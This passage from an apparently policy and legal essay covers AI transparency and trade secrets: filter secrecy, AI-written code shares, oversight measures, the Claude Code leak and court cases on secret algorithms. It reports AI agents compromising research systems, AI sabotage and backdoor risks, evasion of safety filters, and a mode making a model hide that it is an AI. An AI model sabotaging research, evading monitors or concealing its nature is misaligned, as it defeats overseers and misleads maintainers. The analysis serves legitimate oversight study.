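How strong this security argument is depends on what the company discloses. Cofone and Strandburg studied a similar worry, that people will "game" a decision system once they know its rules. They found that disclosure seriously increases this danger only when the rule is an imperfect stand-in for what the decision-maker cares about and people can easily change what it measures without changing the underlying facts. An alarm threshold might well meet these conditions. A rule that two engineers review every code change does not, because nothing an outside attacker types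 into the model will affect whether those reviews happen.

A well-known principle in computer security is that a system's security should not depend on hiding its design. In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy captures the system. The mathematician Claude Shannon later advised designers to assume that the enemy knows the system. Only the key has to stay secret, and users can replace it. Hall and colleagues explain that hiding a design can slow an attacker down, but they object to relying on it because any flaw exists whether or not anyone publishes it, and a company that hides its design loses the help of outsiders who would have found the flaw first. The US standards agency NIST chooses encryption methods through open contests in which candidates publish their full designs and experts try to break them.

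The reply works less well for AI filters. A filter that has learned from examples to recognise dangerous requests has no short key that its owner can replace after a leak, because what it has learned is both the design and the secret. It also recognises danger imperfectly, so knowing exactly which requests it blocks helps an attacker evade it, whereas knowing the design of a good cipher doesn't help an attacker break it. Hall and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They say that publishing the measure an AI system optimises can encourage people to game it and make the system less useful, and that they know of no good parallel in security research.

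AI models are also harder to repair than ordinary software, where a programmer can often close a security hole with a patch. Casper and colleagues report that training a model on the examples it got wrong can fail to fix the underlying problem and may introduce new ones. Publishing a filter's weaknesses may therefore help attackers for longer than the few weeks a software patch usually takes.

A company has good reason to keep a filter's thresholds, internals and training examples from the public, but that reason doesn't apply to an overseer. The more a safeguard depends on attackers not knowing how it works, the more important it is for someone independent to find out how well it would work if they did. Determined attackers can study the product by using it, and the company's own staff may overestimate how much secrecy protects the safeguard.

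### Which details a company may withhold, and from whom

The security argument against public disclosure covers much the same details as the legal definition of a trade secret: weights, new training methods, unpublished test questions, the monitor's source code and the inner workings of filters. It doesn't justify withholding the existence of a review rule, the number of times staff skipped it, or the overall results of safety tests, because none of these would tell an attacker how to get past a filter.

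Trade secrecy does not justify withholding any whole category of detail from a regulator bound to secrecy. If the regulator must decide whether dangerous abilities are hidden in a model, querying the model will probably not be enough, and the company should provide internal signals, training data or both. To check whether engineers followed the review rule, the regulator needs the log and somebody to explain it. The company can still insist on precautions against leaks. It can also withhold details irrelevant to safety, such as the planned price of its next product.

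Regulators may not yet know which questions to ask. Hadfield and Koh observe that tax and competition authorities demand confidential records under settled policies about what firms must do, whereas governments are still working out whether and how to regulate AI. A regulator might have to examine how several developers train their models before it could say which practices are dangerous. If it had to prove in advance that it needed each detail, it might never see the details it needs to identify those practices.

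## Who or what wrote the code

A regulator who checks the code-review rule against the log of changes will find an author's name beside each change, but that engineer may have typed the code, accepted it from an AI model, or copied it from a supplier's library. Code authorship therefore involves three questions: which person was responsible, whether a human or an AI model wrote the code, and whether it came from the company's own staff or from outside. AI companies often publicly discuss how much of their code is written by humans and how much by AI, usually as a single percentage.

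### Why authorship matters for safety

A reviewer catches more mistakes if they are independent of the author. Requiring a second person to approve every change to the monitoring software achieves little if one engineer controls both the author's and the reviewer's accounts, or if the reviewer works for the author and is afraid to object. An overseer can check for independence without learning anyone's name. They only need to know, for example, that engineer 14 wrote the change, engineer 9 approved it, and neither manages the other.

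Companies that use outside code risk running components that none of their staff have examined. In March 2024 a Microsoft engineer discovered a backdoor, a hidden way in for an attacker, in XZ Utils, a compression tool included in many Linux systems. A contributor known only as Jia Tan had spent more than two years winning the trust of the project's maintainers before adding it. Companies that used the tool could not have found the backdoor by reviewing their own engineers' work. They needed to know that their systems contained the tool, which is why security specialists recommend keeping a software bill of materials, a list of every outside component in a program.

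It is often hard to tell from the records whether a human or an AI wrote a piece of code. Developers keep code in version control software, which records the account that submitted each change. If an engineer asks an AI agent for a change and submits it from their own account, the record shows the engineer's name. Some coding tools add a line that credits the model as co-author, but the engineer can delete it.

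Who or what wrote the code matters most when AI also reviews it. Suppose 50 of 1,000 code changes contain a serious flaw. An independent reviewer who misses one flaw in ten lets five through. If the same model writes and reviews the changes, it might miss six in ten of its own flaws because it makes the same mistakes when reviewing as when writing. Then 30 get through. The log would show 1,000 changes and 1,000 reviews in both cases. These rates are invented, and how often a model misses its own flaws will depend on the model and the task. A reviewer model from another developer would probably share fewer of the writing model's mistakes, though two models trained on similar data may still share some.

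Human reviewers may struggle with AI-written code too. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), suggests that a company's existing checks may be better at catching human errors than AI errors. It also considers deliberate harm, such as an AI system inserting a backdoor or sabotaging an experiment. This worry is no longer remote, since in July 2026 OpenAI temporarily shut down part of its training infrastructure after discovering that AI agents had compromised its research systems.

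Knowing who or what wrote the code also helps show how far AI companies have automated their own research. In July 2025 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University held a workshop on this automation. Its report, *When AI Builds AI*, says the experts disagreed about how likely extreme outcomes were, but calls the growing automation of AI research a potential source of "major strategic surprise". If AI speeds up AI research, systems could gain dangerous abilities before regulators have rules for them.

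Chan and colleagues warn of an oversight gap, the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Suppose the humans on a team write about 100 code changes a week, which is as many as its engineers can read carefully. If AI agents raise the output to 400, the same engineers can read only a quarter of it. Agents could also shrink the gap, because they leave detailed logs and a company can watch them continuously, which few human employees would accept.

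### What a single percentage leaves out

A company's engineers and AI models might produce half a million lines of code in a month. Some of it is merged code, which the company has accepted into a shared codebase. The rest is scripts that somebody runs once and throws away.

| Kind of code | Lines | Lines written by AI | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | 100,000 | 50,000 | 50% |
| Throwaway | 400,000 | 380,000 | 95% |
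| All | 500,000 | 430,000 | 86% |

The company could truthfully say that AI writes 50% of its code or 86% of it. Someone worried about flaws in the company's products should ask for the lower figure, because it excludes discarded scripts, which can't cause future failures. Someone studying how much research AI carries out might prefer the higher figure, because it includes the unmerged scripts in which scientists do much of their work.

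Neither figure gives information about a particular system. If the monitoring software accounts for 2,000 of the 100,000 merged lines, AI could have written all of it and 49% of the rest, or none of it and 51% of the rest, and the average would still be 50%. The hospital and the regulator care far more about those 2,000 lines than about the rest.

A dispute over how much code AI writes began in March 2025, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Seven months later, he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that this was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and some companies it worked with. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90% of all code at Anthropic, Amodei said it was true on many teams, but not uniformly. Several news articles reported his first statement to Benioff but left out the qualification.

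Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, examined the claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, drawing on public statements and private conversations with Anthropic employees. It estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines of code, and that only a minority of teams had reached 90%. If the count included all code that was at all useful, such as scripts run once, the share was probably closer to 90% than to 50%. Amodei's figure and Redwood's could therefore both have been accurate, depending on which code was counted.

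Redwood's estimate is informal, and readers cannot check the private conversations behind it. It is also old, and Redwood itself expected the AI-written share of merged code to reach 90% between about December 2025 and June 2026. Its list of what a company must decide before counting is still useful. For example, Redwood left out code that models generate during their own training, because human employees would never have written it. A company that included such code could report almost any share it liked.

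Even an exact share would be a poor measure of how much faster engineers work. If humans wrote as much as before and AI added nine lines for every human one, AI would write 90% of the code and total output would be ten times as large. Redwood Research guessed that the real gain in productivity at that share would be less than double, because AI makes it cheap to produce code of very little value. One reader objected that the quality of Anthropic's merged code would have to have fallen a long way for that to be true, and expected at least a fourfold gain. (Anthropic later reported an average gain of that size among staff who used its Mythos Preview model.)

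Redwood asked Anthropic to publish a precise figure in a system card and explain what the figure covers. A system card is the document a developer releases with a new model to describe the model's tests and risks. Redwood trusts specific claims in system cards more than remarks in interviews because more people check the claims before publication. The request is modest because Anthropic would have to reveal a number and a counting rule but no code.

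### What companies have said about AI-written code

Companies often advertise that AI writes a large share of their code. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company's code* (2026) reports a remark Greg Brockman made at an investor's conference in May. Brockman added that it was hard to know what share AI was not writing. Google's parent company, Alphabet, has said that AI generates 50% of new code at Google. Nobody can rank the companies by these figures, because "new code", "the company's code" and merged code may be quite different things.

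OpenAI and Anthropic both sell coding tools, so a high figure helps them advertise and look ahead of competitors to investors and recruits. Redwood makes this point about Amodei, who had a further incentive to show that the prediction had come true. Published figures are therefore more likely to be too high than too low. Once a company has announced its overall share, it cannot claim that number as a trade secret, although it could still try to protect a breakdown by team or system.

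OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on September 6, is much more detailed, but it does not give the share of code written by AI. It reports how much the company's researchers use coding agents, which are AI models that write and run code with some independence. By mid-August, the median researcher by usage was using more than $600 worth of agent work a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, and a researcher at the 90th percentile was using more than $7,000 worth. The research organisation used about 25 hours of agent time (3.1 eight-hour days) for every eight-hour day of human work. Before June, agents ran for less total time than humans worked.

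Agent hours and human hours are not equivalent, since an agent may do a day's work in minutes or spend hours achieving nothing. OpenAI also counts everyone in its research organisation, including managers, as a researcher, and its figures miss some agent use. It warns that although the amount of code its teams produce is easy to count, nobody is sure how it relates to research progress.

The post's most useful figure for oversight may be the rate of human intervention. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what agents wrote. An intervention might mean that a researcher caught a dangerous mistake or merely reminded the agent which file to open, so the rate does not measure how carefully anyone reviewed the result.

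OpenAI promised to keep publishing such information while "balancing the need to protect security and proprietary information". It did not say which facts it had left out for either reason. Still, it argued that the law should require AI companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with less and less human help. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called at the same time for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules.

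OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* post, from November 18, includes lines of code changed among its measures of output. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports the post's finding that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference, the running of a trained model. An average can conceal such differences, and one company-wide figure would not show an overseer which of these kinds of work a company leaves to agents.

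### Proposals for measuring and reporting

Chan and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI companies have automated their research and how well humans still oversee it. None of them is the share of code that AI wrote. The closest is a measure of defects, for which a company would take random samples of AI-generated work, such as proposed code changes and analyses of experiments. It would record whether a human reviewed each one, what kind of review it was, which defects were found and when. To do this, the company would have to label which parts AI wrote. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, has proposed a standard for such labels.

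With that record, an overseer could compare reviewed and unreviewed work and see whether more flaws were getting through as AI wrote more. Chan and colleagues also rate how sensitive each kind of information would be for a company. The table covers the measures most relevant to authorship and review.

| Measure | Sensitivity, according to Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|
| Staff views on their use of AI | Low |
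| How researchers divide their time, including time spent reviewing AI output | Low to moderate |
| How often oversight systems catch an AI told to sabotage research | Low to moderate |
| Defects in AI-generated work, by level of review | Moderate to high |
| Real incidents in which AI tried to subvert research | Moderate to high |
| AI involvement in major decisions, such as launching a training run | High |

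Some of these ratings have little to do with the risk of rivals copying a company's work. Chan and colleagues consider the defect record sensitive because it could expose poor oversight and raise safety concerns. That gives a company reason to dislike the measure, but as with the skipped safety test, embarrassment alone is a weak basis for a trade secret claim. The company has a stronger claim over a record of major decisions, which could reveal its strategy.

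The paper recommends that governments set up confidential reporting for several measures, including subversion incidents and AI involvement in major decisions, and perhaps publish only industry-wide totals. The defect record is not one of those measures. The paper says the record takes the most effort of the oversight measures it recommends to companies, partly because people disagree about what counts as a defect in anything other than code.

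Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to make reporting mandatory. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the group's framework on October 26, while a federal task force under Jay Clayton was working out the government's relationship with AI developers. ARI had proposed a similar system in August. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (ARI, 2026) would require each of the largest developers to report to the federal government every quarter on how far it had automated its research, and to report any major change within four business days of discovering it. These rules are modeled on how American public companies report to the securities regulator.

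Under the August plan, companies would report quantities that an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work in each category of research and the share of autonomous outputs that a human examined. This plan, too, omits the AI share of code. Companies could add their own estimates, such as how many hours of human research the AI replaced, but only as a supplement. A filing might show that humans examined 15% of the code changes that agents made in a quarter, without including any of the code.

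A review rate can mislead much as an AI share can, because a glance and a careful reading both count as one review. ARI tries to address this with a definition of meaningful oversight. It requires, among other things, that humans can step in before an AI's output enters the wider research process, and that the output arrives slowly enough for a supervisor to assess each action properly. In the team whose output rose to 400 changes a week, engineers who approved all 400 would have a perfect review rate but would probably fail this test.

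The filings would be confidential, and any trade secrets in them would be exempt from disclosure under the Freedom of Information Act. Companies would publish summaries covering only safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive than the rest. The government could inspect a company's internal records if a filing raised questions, and could penalise knowingly false statements. No company would face a penalty merely for a truthful disclosure. That should make it easier to admit a low review rate, although the regulator could still respond with stricter reporting duties or find that the company had broken its own safety framework.

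This design addresses most trade secret objections because it separates disclosure to the government from disclosure to the public. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* goes further on public disclosure, recommending that AI companies publish information about trends and risks in automated research and that Congress pass transparency requirements.

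### Why companies might keep authorship private

Companies have given few reasons for not disclosing who or what wrote their code. OpenAI cites security and proprietary information in general terms. Anthropic built a setting into its coding tool that removes signs of AI authorship. The setting's stated purpose is to keep internal names from leaking. Most other reasons in this debate are inferences by researchers and commentators about what a company might lose through disclosure.

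OpenAI's reasons justify withholding some details. A map of which files AI wrote could help an attacker who knows the model's typical mistakes. A breakdown of agent use by project could show rivals what a company plans to build. But neither concern applies to the company-wide share of merged code that AI wrote, or to the fraction of that code that humans reviewed. Neither concern justifies withholding any of this information from a regulator bound to secrecy.

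Naming engineers could expose them to recruiters and, worse, to criminals. Someone who can approve changes to the monitoring software is a good target for a bribe or a fake email. An overseer can easily reduce this risk by checking independence with ID numbers instead of names. Rivals can already find many of a company's engineers on LinkedIn. These concerns don't apply to disclosing whether a human or an AI wrote the code.

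Staff also have privacy interests. A detailed log can show how much each engineer produces, when they work and how often they make mistakes. Chan and colleagues raise this concern about software that would track how researchers spend their time, and suggest reporting averages across all researchers. In Europe, a log with names would also contain personal data, which the company needs a lawful reason to share. These are good reasons to remove names and publish only totals. An AI model has no such privacy rights, but a log of which engineers rely on it most could embarrass those engineers.

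Disclosure might also reveal how a company treats its suppliers. A contract may forbid the company to name them. Some open-source licences require anyone who distributes a program containing the licensed code to release the whole program's source code, so a list of components might show that the company had broken a licence. AI developers commonly forbid customers to use their models' outputs to build competing models, and a developer that had let a rival's model write its training code would not want to disclose it. A supplier's legitimate wish for confidentiality is a reason to give the list to an overseer rather than the public. A company's wish to hide a broken licence deserves less sympathy, and a court seems unlikely to treat the breach itself as valuable know-how.

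A high share of AI-written code might invite regulation. Chan and colleagues note that evidence of AI outperforming human researchers could alarm people about unemployment or about AI progress running out of control, and ARI thinks developers have an incentive to keep the evidence private. But this is probably not companies' main fear, since their executives boast about the share at conferences and OpenAI has asked for mandatory tracking. They may have more to fear from revealing that people review little of the code. A company can present "AI writes 80% of our code" as progress without mentioning that nobody reads most of it, which would sound negligent.

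### Copyright in AI-written code

Admitting that AI wrote a program could weaken a company's copyright in it, because American copyright law requires a human author. In Thaler v. Perlmutter, the computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture, listing an AI system as its only author. The Copyright Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal. The court did not decide how much a human must contribute to a work made with AI.

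The Copyright Office concluded in a January 2025 report that prompts alone, with the tools then available, do not give a user enough control to be the author of the output. A person can still hold copyright in the parts they wrote, in creative changes to the AI's output, and in a creative selection or arrangement of the material. The Office's 2023 guidance requires applicants for registration to disclose AI-generated material if there is more than a trivial amount of it, and to exclude it from their claim.

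Suppose an engineer designs the structure of a 10,000-line monitor and writes 1,000 of the lines, and an AI model writes the other 9,000 from prompts. The company can probably claim the 1,000 lines and perhaps the overall arrangement. A rival that copied the entire program would be taking a serious risk, but one that copied a single function of 200 AI-written lines might infringe nothing. In either case, the court would need to know who wrote the lines the rival took and how much a human had shaped them, because the AI's 90% share of the whole program would not settle the question.

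Silence therefore protects the company less than it might seem. An American company normally has to register its copyright before it can sue over copying, and it would have to disclose the AI-generated parts on the registration form. Once sued, the rival could ask the court to order the company to produce its development records. Silence mainly helps before a lawsuit, when a vague claim to own everything may be enough to scare off copiers.

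Unlike copyright, trade secret law does not require a human author. A company could announce that AI had written every line of its monitor and keep the same trade secret rights in the code. But as AI writes more of a company's software, copyright will cover less of it, and the company will depend more on secrecy. It may become more reluctant to show the code to anyone, including overseers.

### The Claude Code leak

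On March 31, 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, its AI tool for writing software. The company blamed human error. It had left a file called a source map in a public directory. Programmers can use a source map to translate a compressed program back into its original code. Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, was among the first to notice. Heise online's *Claude Code Leak* reports that the file exposed more than half a million lines of code and that copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours.

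The leak exposed the software around Anthropic's models, but not the models' weights. That software included the parts of Claude Code that gather the information a model needs for a task and let the model use tools and correct its own work. Rivals could learn from that design. Heise online calls it a gold mine for them, though nobody has measured how much they gained.

Anthropic responded to the leak by sending more than 8,100 takedown requests under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, according to a count that heise online takes from the legal blog IPKat. That law gives websites a strong incentive to remove material when a copyright holder complains, without waiting for a court to examine the claim. Anthropic soon narrowed its demands to just under a hundred copies, but GitHub had already blocked thousands of projects in response to its requests. Critics had called for reform of the takedown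 system long before the leak.

The takedowns made authorship important. Reports said that Claude had written about 90% of Claude Code, and heise online concluded that Anthropic's claim to rights over largely machine-generated code was shaky. No court has reached that conclusion, and nobody outside the company knows what the 90% figure measures. Anyone who posted the entire program also copied whatever Anthropic's engineers had written and arranged, so Anthropic's claim against complete copies was probably stronger than the percentage suggests. Its claim over fragments would be much weaker.

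Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, almost immediately created a harder case by using OpenAI's coding tool Codex to help rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language, Python. The result, Claw-Code, became the fastest-growing project in GitHub's history. Its creators say it contains none of Anthropic's files. Copyright does not cover methods of operation, so Anthropic would have to show that the rewrite copied protected expression, not just the design, and that a human had created that expression.

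Trade secret law offered Anthropic little help with the copies. Under the U.S. Code, people can be liable for using a secret if they know that it reached them by mistake, but code that everyone in the industry can read no longer meets the definition of a secret. Anthropic's code had stayed secret until the company itself published it, so Heise online goes too far in inferring that companies can probably no longer protect intellectual property just by keeping source code secret. The case does count against one common argument for refusing inspection, because the leak came from the company's own release process and no regulator or outside evaluator was involved.

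The code also revealed a feature called undercover mode, which applies when Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code to contribute to public software projects. It instructs the model to describe code changes as a human developer would. The model must leave out the names of unreleased models and internal projects, any mention of Claude Code, any hint that it is an AI, and the line that normally credits it as co-author. The mode switches on automatically unless the software recognises one of Anthropic's internal projects, and staff cannot force it off. Customer versions do not include it.

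According to comments in the code, the purpose is to prevent leaks of internal model codenames, project names and other company information. That aim is legitimate, and codenames for unreleased models could well be trade secrets. The aim explains most of the list, including the co-author line, which would name the exact model. But a note reading "written with AI assistance" would reveal no codename, so the aim does not explain why the model may not say that it is an AI. Anthropic may simply have wanted a broad rule that a model could not easily get wrong.

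Whatever the motive, the people who run those public projects lose information they may need. Some open-source projects refuse AI-written contributions or require contributors to label them, and their volunteers may review such code differently. Counting co-author lines would also underestimate how much public code AI writes. The setting is less of an obstacle to an overseer with access to Anthropic's internal projects, because it normally stays off there and the model can still credit itself.

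## What users and people affected by AI decisions can find out

People who are refused a loan, a job or a phone contract by an automated system usually want to know why, and whether the decision was a mistake. In the European Union, data protection law gives people a right to an explanation of many such decisions. The United States has no such general right, although lenders there must give rejected applicants specific reasons. Americans who want to know how a secret scoring system works have mostly had to go to court against the government body that used it.

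### The right to an explanation in Europe

The leading European case is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile operator refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman in Austria, known in the case as CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her a poor credit risk, and she asked why.

Austria's data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic behind the decision. The agency had told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It challenged the order in court, arguing that a trade secret entitled it to say nothing more. It lost in October 2019 but still gave her no further information. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that she had received enough information. CK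 sued again, and the Vienna court noticed that the information the agency had sent her showed a very good credit standing, while the score behind the refusal showed the opposite. The court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

CK's right comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. It covers decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It applies to a credit agency even when the phone company makes the actual refusal, because the Court of Justice held in 2023 that producing a score counts as a decision if the recipient relies heavily on it. But the right may not apply if a bank clerk weighs the score along with other evidence and decides independently.

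An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought that, to check the agency's answer, CK needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had assigned her for each factor, and a year of scores calculated by the same rule. In February 2025, the Court of Justice instead required companies to explain, briefly and in plain language, the procedure and principles they actually applied. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step doesn't meet this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough to help somebody contest the decision. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different.

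Suppose the agency required a score of 60 and gave CK 52, partly because its records showed three changes of address in two years. It could tell her that with only one change she would have scored 61. She could then point out that the records were wrong, or argue that moving house does little to predict whether she will pay a €10 bill. The agency would reveal something about how it treats address changes, but nothing about its other factors. But CK would have to trust the agency's account of how the score worked, and the agency had already given her one explanation that did not match the result.

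The judgment partly solves this problem through confidential disclosure. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's in each case and decides how much the person may see. The authority's staff have a duty of secrecy that continues after they leave. An Austrian law generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court of Justice ruled that law incompatible with the GDPR because no country may decide the outcome in advance.

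Trade secrecy can therefore still keep the details from CK, but not from the authority, which can compare the formula with the explanation she received. The court did not say how much weight to give a trade secret, so authorities in different countries may decide similar cases differently. The procedure is also slow. By the time of the judgment, CK had been waiting more than five years for the agency to obey a ruling in her favour.

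The same approach could apply to the patient whose account an AI company closed after its monitor flagged a message, if the closure affected the patient seriously enough. The company could say which messages led to the closure and what would have avoided it. But with a safety filter, unlike a credit score, an attacker could open many accounts, collect these explanations and work out roughly where the alarm threshold lies. So the company would have a reasonable case for giving the patient a general explanation and the authority a precise one.

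### Secret scores in American courts

American challenges usually rely on due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure when the government takes away someone's life, liberty or property. This guarantee does not bind private companies, so it would not have helped CK against a phone operator.

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence. Wisconsin prosecutors had accused him of driving the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty to two lesser charges. The sentencing judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending by comparing a defendant with a group of similar people. COMPAS rated Loomis high on all three of its risk scales. The accompanying investigation report warned that the scores were not meant to determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The judge nevertheless cited the risk assessment in ruling out probation,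 and imposed six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, would not reveal how the program weighed its factors. An expert witness for Loomis testified that the judge did not know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin. But the Supreme Court of Wisconsin, in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), unanimously upheld the sentence. The judge had other reasons for it, and Loomis could see the scores and check the answers they were based on. The court ordered that future reports carry warnings, but it did not give defendants access to the method. Today's General Counsel's *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing* notes that the warnings mention the company's secrecy and the lack of validation testing in Wisconsin.

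Checking the answers is a poor substitute for knowing how much each one counts toward the score. If the report correctly recorded that a defendant was first arrested at 17, the defendant could not argue that the program gave that fact too much weight. From a warning, the judge learns that something is missing, but not whether the score is too high or too low. There was also good reason to doubt that the program should be used in sentencing, since its developer said he had not designed it for that purpose, according to the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016).

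Teachers in Houston had more success a year later. Their school district rated them partly by how much their students' test scores grew compared with the state average, using software from the company SAS. For several years these ratings made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas found that SAS had refused to show its algorithms to the teachers or even the district. The district did not audit the scores or hire anyone else to. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could, but still failed to reproduce the scores.

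The judge let the teachers' claim of unfair procedure go forward because people threatened with dismissal must be told the reason in enough detail to show any error. He did not order SAS to open its software to them. He wrote that when a public agency makes high-stakes employment decisions with secret algorithms that deny due process, "the proper remedy is to overturn the policy" (quoted in Ravitch, 2017, *Audrey Amrein Beardsley Reviews the Court Decision Slamming VAM*). The district later settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not verify.

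Under this remedy, SAS could keep its code private, but the district could no longer use the results to fire people. If more courts took this approach, vendors would have a commercial reason to allow inspection, because agencies would be reluctant to buy scores they could not defend. The remedy would help defendants like Loomis less, because a judge can usually cite other reasons for a sentence.

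### Source code in criminal trials

A defendant has the strongest claim to see a program when prosecutors use its output as evidence of guilt. After a fatal shooting in Jersey City in 2017, police arrested Corey Pickett and found a revolver and a ski mask along his escape route. Some of the DNA samples from these items were too small or too mixed for traditional analysis, so prosecutors sent the data to the company Cybergenetics, whose program TrueAllele linked Pickett to both. TrueAllele calculates a likelihood ratio, which measures how much more probable the DNA data are if the suspect contributed to the mixture than if an unrelated person did.

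TrueAllele's creator, Mark Perlin, testified for two days at a hearing on whether the science was reliable enough for a jury. Before cross-examining him, Pickett's lawyers asked for the source code. Cybergenetics offered to let the defence expert read it on the company's computer, under video surveillance, taking notes only by hand. Any breach would carry an automatic penalty of $1 million. The program has about 170,000 lines, and Perlin estimated that someone reading ten lines an hour would need eight and a half years. He meant this to show that reading the code was unreasonable, but the appeal judges took it as evidence that the company's offer was inadequate.

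In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), the Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey gave the defence access to the code and to records of its design, testing, bugs and changes. A defendant must first show a particular need for the material, and access comes under a protective order, which limits who may see it and how they may use it. The judges left the details to the trial court but criticised the automatic penalty and the rule about handwritten notes. They considered the defence's own proposal reasonable. It would let an expert run software on the code and copy relevant lines, exclude anyone with an interest in a competing product, and punish wilful violations.

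The court cited an earlier case in which inspecting the code had exposed a problem. New York City's medical examiner had used a DNA program called FST in thousands of prosecutions. After a federal judge allowed its code to be examined, reviewers discovered that it dropped some of the data from its calculations without notifying the user. The medical examiner stopped using it. The judges also cited coding errors in STRmix, another rival of TrueAllele, but that example is weaker. They acknowledged that testing had revealed those errors before anyone inspected the code, and STRmix (2021) complained that some of the briefs in the case had misdescribed its software.

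The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler argues for a broader rule in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She contends that companies should have no trade secret privilege in criminal cases, meaning no special right to withhold relevant evidence because it is a trade secret. Trade secret law exists to stop unfair competition, and a murder defendant who wants to examine DNA software is not competing with the company that makes it. Courts already use protective orders to keep secrets confidential when rival companies have to exchange them in lawsuits. It would be strange to let a company obtain a competitor's code in a patent dispute but deny a defendant facing life in prison the code that produced the evidence.

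Vendors reply that the code is valuable to competitors and that a defendant does not need it. Perlin told the New Jersey court that at least ten other groups had developed similar software, and pointed to more than thirty validation studies. In Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, an expert witness for TrueAllele asks why anyone would spend ten years reading code when they could test the program on data. The article describes one such test, which ran five publicly available programs on the DNA from a gun in another case and found that all five linked the suspect to the gun.

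That is good evidence that the link was not just a product of TrueAllele. But the likelihood ratios ranged from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion, a ten-billion-fold difference. An older version of one program, likeLTD, gave the lowest figure, and a newer version gave 2.56 trillion. The newer method may extract more information from the same sample, but a jury would still want to know which figure to believe. Testing cannot fully settle this because, as the New Jersey judges noted, a likelihood ratio has no true value to compare it with. A breathalyser's reading, by contrast, can be compared with a blood test. It also matters whether the tests are independent, and Perlin was an author of six of TrueAllele's seven peer-reviewed validation studies.

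Wexler's proposal seems right for software that produces evidence of guilt, since a protective order deals with the main commercial risk. Most American courts have been less willing to grant access. Cybergenetics' *TrueAllele Source Code* lists 24 cases in which the code was at issue, and only two, Pickett's and one in Virginia, led to a protective order. A Georgia court refused access as recently as February 2026. Even close scrutiny may not lead a court to exclude the evidence. After a hearing in another murder case, *State of New Jersey v. Paul J. Caneiro* (2025), the Superior Court of New Jersey refused to exclude results from STRmix.

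### What business customers can find out

Houston's school district paid SAS for scores but could not see how SAS calculated them. How much a business customer learns depends largely on the contract it negotiates. Customers usually start with a security questionnaire, then ask for audit reports or summaries under a non-disclosure agreement, and sometimes obtain the right to do their own audit.

The table shows what each could tell the hospital about its supplier's code-review rule.

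| What the hospital gets | What it could learn | What it would still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to a security questionnaire | The company says it has the rule | Whether engineers follow it |
| SOC 2 Type 2 report | Whether the changes the auditor sampled had a review | What happened to the other changes, and how careful the reviews were |
| Summary of a test by hired hackers | How serious the flaws they found were | Whether the review rule would have caught those flaws |
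| Audit under the contract | Whatever the agreed records show | Anything the contract excludes, often including source code |

A questionnaire is cheap and covers a lot of ground, but it relies on the supplier's own answers. Its main value may be legal, because a customer that relied on a false answer might be able to sue or cancel the contract. A Type 2 report is stronger evidence. Unlike the Type 1 report METR published, it covers a period, commonly three to twelve months, and includes the auditor's tests of whether the controls worked.

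Those tests rely on samples. If engineers skipped the review for one change in twenty and the auditor checked 25 changes at random, the chance of finding at least one skipped review would be about 72%. If they skipped one in a hundred, it would be only about 22%. A clean report is therefore good evidence against widespread neglect, but weaker evidence against rare lapses.

An audit clause can let customers learn more, and European law sometimes requires one. Under the GDPR, a supplier that handles personal data on a customer's behalf must let the customer audit how it meets its data protection duties. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires banks and other financial firms to include rights of access, inspection and audit in their contracts for technology services that support critical functions. A supplier with thousands of customers can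 reasonably object to a separate visit from each. Customers can instead share an auditor, or accept an existing report and reserve visits for serious incidents.

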